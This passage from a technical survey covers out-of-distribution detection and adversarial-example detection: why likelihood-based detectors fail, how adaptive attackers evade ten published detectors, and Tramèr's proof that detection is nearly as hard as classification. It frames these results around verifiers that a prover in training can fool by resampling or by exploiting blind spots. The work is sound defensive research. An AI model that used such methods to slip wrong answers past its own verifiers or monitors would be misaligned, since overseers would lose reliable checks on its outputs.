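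A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones, and so do worse than guessing. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other types of generative model and several other pairs of data sets. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

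Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation around them. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Inputs from a narrower bell curve with the same centre fall closer to the peak, so they have a higher average density even though they come from another source. Making images greyer, which reduces their variation, did raise their likelihood. The mathematical argument is a rough approximation for a simplified version of Glow, but it correctly predicts which data sets get the higher scores.

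In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a more general reason. In many dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike anything the distribution produces. Take a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about √3072, or 55, units away, because so much more of the space is out there. The samples occupy what information theorists call the typical set, where the log-likelihood is close to its average value. This suggests flagging inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high:

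flag a batch if | average of −log *p*(*x*) over the batch − *H* | > ε,

where *H* is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training data. The threshold ε comes from repeated random samples of held-out familiar data.

Nalisnick and colleagues report that this test caught several of the cases that plain likelihood had missed, but that results for the same pair of data sets varied drastically between types of model. The test also can't detect a source whose typical inputs all lie within the model's typical set. More varied training data makes that set larger, which increases the risk of missing such a source. Choi and colleagues had also considered typicality but concluded that it wasn't a crucial factor.

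Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied the problem in medicine, where unfamiliar inputs are routine. By one estimate, 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has identified. Ren and colleagues trained a generative model on DNA from known bacteria, but its likelihood distinguished known bacteria from new ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the DNA letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether a bacterium is new.

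Their repair was to cancel out such background statistics. They trained a second model on copies of the data in which they had changed letters at random, usually 10–20% of them. The changes destroy the distinctive patterns but leave much of the background intact. The score is then

log *p*(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*),

where *p*₀ is the second model's density. Ren and colleagues report much better detection than with plain likelihood for both DNA and images. But as *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out, the repair requires both models to capture the background equally well. It also needs a suitable mutation rate, which Ren and colleagues usually chose with the help of some unfamiliar examples.

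Simplicity is a similar confounder for images. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes evidence that the likelihood a model assigns to an image closely follows how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the image. Simple images therefore score as familiar whatever they depict.

### What the scores measure

Yucen Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that small improvements to these scores won't fix the problem, because the scores measure how unusual an input's features are or how uncertain its label is, not how likely the input is to come from a different source.

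Their clearest example is a network trained to tell apart airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with those of cats. Nothing in the network's training had required it to represent the difference between cats and dogs.

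Yucen Li and colleagues tested how much of this error a better score could remove. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images: objects from other classes, textures, and plants and animals. For each pairing of network and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no such unfamiliar images to learn from. On the difficult sets, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate new familiar images from new unfamiliar ones. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear oracle might do better.

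They then measured how much irrelevant features worsen detection with the Mahalanobis distance. Using both familiar and unfamiliar images, they found the directions in which the features varied most and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the best result. This choice, made with hindsight, raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, the more recent type of network in the test, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. So the features contained much of the needed information, but the detector could not isolate it without hindsight. The best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on the others, so a builder can't choose them once and reuse them.

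Scores based on the labels mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones and vice versa. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the right label uncertain even though the photograph is familiar. The AUROC for telling these from unfamiliar objects was only about 0.6. Striped textures often got high confidence, and the scores separated them from familiar images no better than chance. A softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar sets.

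The experiment most similar to verifying written answers used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The unfamiliar examples were sentence pairs based on image captions. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, four scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of the unfamiliar ones, so flagging pairs at random would have worked just as well. This may do little harm, since the task is the same and the model may judge the new pairs correctly, but if it misjudged them, the scores would not help anyone notice.

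### Repairs that fell short

Yucen Li and colleagues tested most of the popular remedies. Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores together helped with textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images. It improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have handled.

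A builder can also give the classifier an extra class for everything else. One such network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, since these resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Nguyen and colleagues' "fooling" class had the same limitation.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much plausible models disagree, a practical test similar to the KWIK learner's. This disagreement disappears as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. An ensemble also can't rely on the KWIK learner's assumption that one of its hypotheses is true, so all its members may label a cat as a dog.

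Newer generative models did no better. A diffusion transformer, a type of model that produces high-quality images, did reasonably well on plants and animals but failed badly at detecting textures. A better fit can even hurt detection. When the researchers deliberately worsened the fit of a simple density model of ImageNet features, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar objects.

The best argument against their pessimism is that scale helps. At the 95% threshold, the softmax score of a standard network accepted 77% of images of unfamiliar objects, while the largest network tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%. A network that has learned from very varied data is more likely to represent the difference between a cat and a dog, even if its final task doesn't need that distinction. Modern verifiers usually start from such a network. Yucen Li and colleagues agree that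 broad pre-training helps, but they find that the gains on similar-looking objects come slowly, and their oracle still left an error of over 5% for the largest network.

### A badly posed task

They blame these failures on how researchers have posed the task, and don't conclude that novelty detection is "fundamentally difficult". A dog is easy to distinguish from a truck, and a network would learn to do it if its training required it. They want methods that directly estimate how likely an input is to come from a different source.

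Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires deciding which differences matter, because every new input differs from the training data in some way. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with equal numbers of dogs and cats. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will score a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat. If the goal is to detect other animals, the model should ignore breed and score dogs and cats alike. A verifier needs to detect the differences that make its verdicts wrong, and the training inputs alone don't identify them.

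Detecting unfamiliar inputs also requires some idea of where they come from. By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* came from elsewhere are proportional to *p*(*x* | elsewhere)/*p*(*x*), and a model of the training data gives only the denominator. Yucen Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar data come from the one centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from the one centred on 2. A perfect density model treats −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left flags the largest values first and reaches about 0.92, the best possible. If the unfamiliar data were centred on −2 instead, the same wrong model would score 0.08.

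So the target of novelty detection is less fixed than it first appeared, because the best detector depends on where unfamiliar inputs come from, even when the training data stay the same. For a verifier in training, the unfamiliar inputs come from the prover.

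## From 2017: detecting altered inputs proves nearly as hard as classifying them

The detectors in the previous section missed inputs that nobody had disguised. Around the same time, other researchers were trying to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels them. By 2017, researchers had proposed many classifiers meant to label such images correctly, but most had failed. Several groups therefore tried to flag altered images and refuse to classify them, which looked easier. A verifier with a novelty detector also depends on detection being the easier task.

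### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, each against up to three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know a detector exists and tries only to fool the classifier. The second knows everything about the detector, including its trained parameters, and tries to fool both at once. The third knows the detector's design and training method but has to practise on a copy trained on other data.

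They measured how much the attacker had to change each image, using the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. A good detector should either catch the altered images or force the attacker to make much larger changes. The table gives the results for the first two attackers on handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
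|---|---|---|
| An extra class for altered images | Caught 98.5% on digits; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false alarms | Always succeeded on digits, with changes 10% larger |
| A second network that reads the image | Caught 98% on digits; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false alarms | Always succeeded on digits, with changes 13% larger |
| A second network that reads internal activations | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded, with changes 34% larger but still invisible |
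| Minor statistical components of the image | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| A classifier limited to the main components | Not reported | Succeeded more easily than against an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of internal activations | Caught 62% on digits with 37% false alarms; 56% with 40% on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
| A statistical test on whole sets of images | Failed, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
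| Density of the training data's features | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on digits, with changes 86% larger and starting to show |
| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random | Caught 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time; on CIFAR-10, changes five times as large but still invisible |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | Undid 80% of the weakest attacks on digits | Succeeded with no larger changes |

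Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against the attacker who didn't try to evade detection. The developers had often tested weaker attacks. For example, the network that reads internal activations caught 99% of images from two older attacks but far fewer from a stronger one.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. To test this for the extra-class detector, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half the training data and the defender the other half. Images that fooled the attacker's copy also fooled the real system 98% of the time. The changes to the images were only 4% larger than those needed without a detector.

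Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that altered digits differ from real ones in their minor statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the image, where the pixels of real digits are almost always exactly zero. Typical attacks change those pixels slightly, but an attacker who knows about the detector can leave them alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such blank border.

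The feature density result is the most relevant to novelty detection because this detector directly measures how familiar an image is. It flags an image whose internal features lie far from those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored the altered image as more familiar than the original 80% of the time, even though the attacker had not tried to fool the detector.

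The random-disagreement detector did best. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the method that had worked on the others, it still caught 60% of the altered images. They then worked out why the attack had failed and redesigned it, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time. The first test alone might have made the detector look fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner still considered this detector the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken, because an attacker had to find changes that fooled many versions of the network at once.

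### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that any robust detector contains the information needed to build a robust classifier. This result gives a general reason to doubt that detection is much easier than classification.

He treats a classifier and its detector as a single function *f*, which gives each input either a label or a rejection. This makes *f* a selective classifier, so the result also covers a verifier with a novelty detector attached. Let *d* be a distance between inputs and ε the perturbation budget. The system succeeds on a clean input *x* with true label *y* if

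- *f*(*x*) = *y*, and
- for every altered input *x̂* with *d*(*x*, *x̂*) ≤ ε, *f*(*x̂*) is either *y* or a rejection.

Its robust risk with detection is the share of clean inputs on which it fails. The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier can't reject inputs, so its robust risk is the share of clean inputs for which some *x̂* within the budget gets a wrong label.

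Tramèr's Theorem 4 says that if a detector has robust risk β at distance ε, one can build a classifier with robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input *x̂*. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search all inputs within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

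To see why this works, suppose the classifier mislabels some *x̂* that lies within ε/2 of a clean input *x*. If the wrong label came from step 1, the detector itself accepted *x̂* with a wrong label, so it failed on *x*. If it came from step 2, the detector gave a wrong label to some *x*′ within ε/2 of *x̂*. By the triangle inequality,

*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x*′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

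so *x*′ was within the detector's budget and the detector again failed on *x*. If the classifier had to guess, the detector rejected everything within ε/2 of *x̂*. That includes *x* itself, and rejecting a clean input also counts as a failure. The classifier therefore fails only on clean inputs where the detector fails too.

### An example on a line

Suppose inputs are points on a line, with a clean point at 0 labelled A and another at 10 labelled B. A detector accepts these two points with the right labels and rejects everything else. If an attacker starts at 0 and moves the input anywhere short of 10, the detector rejects the result. The detector is therefore robust to changes of any size below 10, say up to 9.8, so by the theorem there is a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 4.9.

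If the attacker moves the clean point at 0 to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from −0.9 to 8.9, finds the clean point at 0 and outputs its label, A. For an input of 6, it searches from 1.1 to 10.9, finds the clean point at 10 and outputs B. Between 0 and 10, it gives the label of the nearest clean point, except in a narrow gap around 5, where it finds neither clean point and guesses.

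This also shows why detection works at twice the distance that classification does. An input at 5 could have come from either clean point, so no classifier can be right in both cases, but a detector only has to flag that 5 isn't a clean point.

A detector for real images can't accept only its training examples, because it would then reject every new image. Suppose this one accepts everything up to 2 as A and everything from 8 up as B. An attacker who starts at 0 now only has to reach 8, so the budget the detector can withstand falls to just under 8, and the classifier's to just under 4. Accepting more natural variation brings the two accepted regions closer together.

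Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. To protect one bit, a sender can repeat it three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three. But she can correct only one, because if two flips turn 000 into 011, the nearest valid message is 111 and she decodes it wrongly. In general, a code that can detect *n* errors can correct *n*/2 of them, rounded down. In this comparison, clean inputs are the valid messages and the attacker's change is the set of flipped bits.

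### The reverse construction

Tramèr's Theorem 5 covers the reverse direction, from classifier to detector. If a classifier has robust risk β at distance ε/2, one can build from it a detector with robust risk of at most β at distance ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of each input and rejects the input if the classifier gives any point there a different label.

Suppose *x̂* is an altered input within ε of a clean input *x*, and this detector accepts it with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of *x̂*, including the point halfway between *x* and *x̂*. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of *x*, so the classifier wasn't robust on *x*. Tramèr states this theorem for any distance metric, although the proof needs a halfway point, which exists under ordinary metrics for images but not between two words that differ by a single letter.

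The detector gains this robustness by rejecting some clean inputs. For example, if a classifier on the line switches from A to B at 5 and ε/2 is 4, the detector rejects everything between 1 and 9, including any clean input at 2, which the classifier would have labelled correctly. In general, the detector's accuracy on clean inputs is no better than the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Neither construction requires more training data, because each only changes how the system processes an input after training. Detection and classification therefore need the same amount of training data, apart from the factor of two in distance. Limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If no classifier can get its robust risk below β at distance ε, no detector can do so at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives ε/2 here, but his theorem supports only 2ε.) One such limit is a known trade-off, on some tasks, between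 accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack.

### Checking fourteen published claims

For a neural network, the search in step 2 takes far too much computation to carry out exactly, so the theorem doesn't provide a useful classifier. Tramèr used it to check whether published results for detectors were plausible. His example is a detector claimed to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each colour value can change by up to 8/255 of its full range. By the theorem, this would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without outside images had about 79% at 4/255, so researchers would be very suspicious of the classifier claim, though the equivalent claim about a detector looks much more modest.

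He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where the developers reported only separate error rates, he added the rates of the detector's false alarms, its misses and the classifier's ordinary errors, then subtracted the total from 100%. This can count the same mistake twice, so it may understate what the developers claimed. Even so, the claimed results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

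One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against changes of up to 2.9, on the measure Carlini and Wagner used. This implies that a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45 is possible, but the best known classifier had only 30%. Another detector in the audit used the Mahalanobis distance. Its developers' results implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% at 20/255, while the best classifier had 59% at 10/255.

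The oddest case was a detector for altered images of digits, tested against changes of up to 8.9, much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a 3 with a genuine picture of another digit, which no detector could recognise as altered. The developers nevertheless reported missing at most 5% of attacks, with at most 20% false alarms. Their attack was adaptive, but it can't have been close to the strongest possible.

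The audit doesn't prove the 12 claims false. They could be true if a computationally intensive search at test time made classifiers far more robust without more data. Tramèr doubts this, because data appears to limit robustness more than computing power does. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images, already achieves 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, but this robustness is hard to extend to new images. A simpler explanation for the claims is that most developers had tested only fixed attacks, made without knowledge of the detector.

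Tramèr's baseline classifiers date from 2019 to 2021, and the best classifiers have improved since. In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed a top robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The work that supplied Tramèr's CIFAR-10 baseline had reached 64.58% at the same budget without outside photographs. The top model dates from 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in this category, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same model first.

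The new record doesn't make the largest claims look plausible. A classifier's robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so no model on the leaderboard can exceed 73.71% at 10/255, whereas the Mahalanobis detector's results imply 81% at that budget. The leaderboard has no comparable update for the claim of 75% at 2.9, because its standard budget for that kind of distance is only 0.5.

### What a factor of two is worth

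Certified defences allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the strength of the attack. A certified classifier comes with a method for proving that no change within the budget can alter its label for a given input. Tramèr compared one such classifier for CIFAR-10 with a certified detector at twice the distance:

| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Classifier's budget | Certified accuracy without detection |
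|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

These figures closely fit the factor of two, but they come from only one detector and one classifier. The theorem is also less informative about certified systems, because more computation can certainly improve certificates. In principle, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget.

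In the table, robust accuracy at 8/255 is 37% for the detector and 33% for the classifier. Abstention gains only four percentage points here, but it can gain much more when robust accuracy falls quickly with distance. On the measure used for the claim at 2.9, Tramèr's baseline classifier had a robust accuracy of 66% at 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2. By Theorem 5, one could turn it into a detector with a robust accuracy of at least 66% at 1.7, where the classifier alone must have between 10% and 30%. Abstention would therefore at least double the accuracy under attack in this case, so "nearly as hard" understates its benefit.

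But that detector might also reject or mislabel about a third of the clean images. A verifier like this would send many ordinary answers to the slower check even when no one is attacking. The detector would also still need the compute-intensive search.

Certification can replace the search. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the classifier's most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability *p*, the label cannot change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, this certified radius is about 0.64. A builder could reject every input with a smaller radius. By the halfway-point argument, an attacker who starts from a correctly labelled, accepted image would then have to move at least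 1.28 to get a wrong label accepted. (In practice, the system estimates *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.)

More noise can give larger certified radii, but it reduces accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses the amount of noise separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6–20.0% over earlier methods that also adapt the noise, at radii between 0.5 and 1. Gains like this improve detectors too, since a certified classifier can serve as a detector at twice the radius.

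### Whether detection needs less computation

The theorem allows that detection could take much less computation than classification. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a task for which a very robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn one. This doesn't show that learning a robust detector is hard for the same task, because a detector would only yield a classifier that needs a slow search, and their result rules out only fast ones. Tramèr asks whether detectors can be turned into classifiers efficiently, but considers this implausible, at least by his method.

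This gap matters less for natural images than it might seem. People can still recognize images after small alterations, so some efficient process for classifying them robustly must exist, even if nobody knows how to train a network to do it.

For open-ended tasks, detecting altered inputs may even be harder than answering them correctly. With a handful of possible labels, a system that can check an answer can also produce one by trying each label in turn. It can't do this for an essay or a proof. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites Gluch and Goldwasser, who proved that for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's outputs. Nobody can therefore assume that detection is easier for free-form answers.

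### A cheaper check on nearby inputs

The detector in Theorem 5 searches every nearby input for a change of label. Trying only a few takes much less computation. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a detector that makes six mild changes to each image: a slight rotation, more brightness, more contrast, a little noise, a little blur and compression. Its consistency score is the average of two numbers, the share of changes that leave the label the same and one minus the average shift in confidence. If five of the six changes leave the label the same and confidence shifts by 0.1 on average, the score is about 0.87.

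On clean images, the score was a worse guide to the classifier's errors than its ordinary confidence. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.904 for consistency and 0.920 for confidence. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let γ be the gap between the two largest logits, and let Δ be the list of changes in all the logits when the image changes. The label can change only if

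γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of that list as a vector. The classifier's output already includes γ, so consistency can add information only if wrong answers tend to have larger or smaller Δ than right ones with the same γ. In a related experiment, they found almost no such difference. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the change identified errors with an AUROC of 0.515, about as well as guessing.

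The results differed for attacked images, as predicted before the experiment. An attack makes the classifier highly confident in a wrong label, but mild changes such as blurring partly undo it. Against an attack that ignored the detector, consistency separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255, 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. Confidence did worse than guessing, with its AUROC falling from 0.37 to 0.02 over the same range.

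Kalita and Singh then tested an adaptive attack on four of the networks. It tried to change the label while keeping the new label stable under the six changes, with three settings for how much weight to give stability:

| Weight on stability | Labels changed (4/255, 8/255) | Detector's AUROC (4/255, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98%, 100% | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Middle | 70%, 86% | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Strongest | 6%, 9% | 0.09, 0.05 |

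At the strongest setting, attacked images seemed more stable than clean ones, but the attack rarely changed the label. The researchers conclude that, with this objective, an attacker can rarely fool the classifier while keeping the image stable. The middle setting is less reassuring, because the attack still changed most labels and the detector was not much better than guessing. These figures don't show how many successful attacks would get past a particular detection threshold, because the AUROC covers all attacked images, including those whose labels stayed the same.

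They tested no stronger adaptive attacks and do not claim robustness. Tramèr's theorem gives reason to expect that a stronger attack would do better. Without a detector, an attack at 4/255 fooled these networks 98% of the time. If six mild changes made them truly hard to fool at 8/255, an exhaustive search could turn the same networks into robust classifiers at 4/255 without any adversarial training. The audit gave readers reason to distrust accidental breakthroughs of this kind.

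### When there is no useful distance

Tramèr's argument requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and even some attacks on images don't meet this condition. An adversarial patch is a connected block of pixels that an attacker can change freely, and researchers usually measure it by its size. Changing one pixel in the top-left corner takes a patch of size one, as does changing one in the bottom-right corner, but a single patch that covers both has to span almost the whole image. This violates the triangle inequality, so the proof of Theorem 4 fails for patches.

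The theorem also assumes that the attacker starts with a clean, familiar input. But a prover can write an answer from scratch, and an attacker can disguise a plainly unfamiliar input as a familiar one. Some guarantees for abstention don't rely on distance, but they have other requirements, such as access to unlabelled test inputs.

One way to measure the distance between two written answers is to count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so Theorem 4 applies, but a budget of edits no longer separates harmless changes from serious ones. Rewording a correct proof can take hundreds of edits and leave it correct, while replacing "<" with "≤" takes one edit and can make it wrong. Measuring distance by a network's internal features can also fail, since the network in the previous section gave dogs and cats nearly the same features.

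The definition of robustness does not work here, because it assumes that every input within the budget has the same true label as the original. Suppose a verifier correctly accepts a valid proof, and a one-character edit then makes the proof invalid. Under Tramèr's definition, the verifier succeeds if it still accepts the edited proof and fails if it calls the proof invalid.

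## From 2018: inputs that look familiar and are wrong

An invalid proof that differs from a valid one by a single character may look just like the proofs in a verifier's training data. If the verifier accepts it, a novelty detector could also miss it, for two reasons. The proof may be in-distribution because the source of the training data sometimes produces such errors, in which case even a perfect detector would pass it. Alternatively, the source might never produce such a proof, but the detector ignores the same detail as the verifier. Since 2018, researchers have deliberately produced both failures, mostly with images and artificial data.

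### Errors on perfectly familiar inputs

To be sure that an input is familiar, one has to know exactly where the data come from. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses an invented data set, often called "adversarial spheres". It consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to say which. All points on a sphere are equally likely, so a perfect novelty detector would accept every one.

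The researchers trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones. It made no errors, so its true error rate is very probably below 1 in 6 million. They then moved points in small steps that made the network less confident in the right answer, putting each point back on its own sphere after every step. This search found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 from a random point. Two random points on that sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart.

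A simpler network shows how a classifier can pass 20 million tests and still have errors so close by. It rotates the input, squares each of the 500 coordinates *z*ᵢ, multiplies each square by a learned weight αᵢ and answers "inner" if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all the weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it also made no errors in 20 million tests, yet more than half of its weights were outside that range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the sum depends mainly on the average weight, which was within the range. But if one weight is 1.2, the point on the inner sphere along that weight's axis gets a sum of 1.2, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere.

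Random tests almost never include such a point, but a search can find one directly. More data solved the problem here, since the same network got all 500 weights right when it trained on 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another classifier that handles the spheres robustly, so these errors aren't inherent to the task.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on the spheres, any classifier with a small but fixed error rate has errors close to most points. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

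Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of dimensions. The reason is that in many dimensions almost the whole surface of a sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one calls north. With 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.045. The errors are farthest from everything else, on average, if they all sit in a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the surface has to reach down to a height of 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 away from it. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

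The researchers argue that nothing therefore distinguishes the errors an attacker finds from other errors. Most errors of any kind are close to a correctly classified point, so a detector has no sign of tampering to look for.

Real data are less uniform than a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network's actual errors covered 0.7% and were only 1.3 away, much closer than the geometry requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The sphere experiment is still a warning about testing verifiers, because even 20 million correct verdicts on random familiar inputs didn't rule out errors that a search could find.

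### A thousand tries

A prover can also find errors without any clever search, just by trying many answers. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 0.1% of familiar wrong answers. If a prover submits 1,000 independent ones, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A perfect novelty detector doesn't change this number, since every answer is familiar. To keep the chance below 1%, the verifier would have to accept fewer than about 1 in 100,000 wrong answers.

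Many verifiers in use are much less accurate than this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed how eight language models judged wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 51% of the wrong answers. The original tests for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, passed between 1.5% and 31% of wrong programs, depending on which model had written them. These rates cover familiar and unfamiliar answers together, and nobody had tried to fool the verifiers.

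| Wrong answers accepted | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1.5% (HumanEval tests, lowest rate) | 14% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 31% (HumanEval tests, highest rate) | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

*Chance that the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer, if the tries are independent*

In practice, tries aren't independent, because a model's wrong answers to the same question often resemble each other. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers on one question in a hundred and none on the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries on a single random question now have only about a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. One try on each of 1,000 random questions still has a 63% chance, and a prover in training works through many questions and is rewarded for repeating whatever succeeded.

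Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers got past at least six of the eight judges. When Iyengar took the majority verdict of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut false acceptances by a quarter.

Selection also does damage when the prover is honest. Suppose a system generates answers until the verifier accepts one. If a share *p* of the answers is correct, and the verifier accepts a share τ of the correct ones and *f* of the wrong ones, the accepted answer is correct with probability

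τ*p* / (τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With τ = 90% and *f* = 0.1%, this is 99% on a question that the model gets right one time in ten, but only 47% on one that it gets right one time in a thousand. Generating more answers can't raise either number, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) emphasise in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. In their experiments with programming tasks, some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by a stronger one even with unlimited tries. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual grading however many solutions the models generated, and more false positives on harder problems.

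The false-acceptance rate also depends on the prover. In Iyengar's data, the 1.5% rate was for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and the 31% rate was for GPT-4o, a much stronger one whose wrong programs were presumably closer to being right. Adjusting the threshold for each prover removed the effect for verifiers that give a score, but tests that a program either passes or fails have no threshold to adjust. A developer who measures a rate of 0.1% with one prover therefore has to measure it again as the prover improves.

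### Changes that a network ignores

The sphere network made errors on inputs that any detector should accept. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that don't respond when an input changes in ways that matter. A network is invariant to a change if its output stays the same. Some invariance is necessary, since a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. Invariance is excessive if the output stays the same even when the true label changes.

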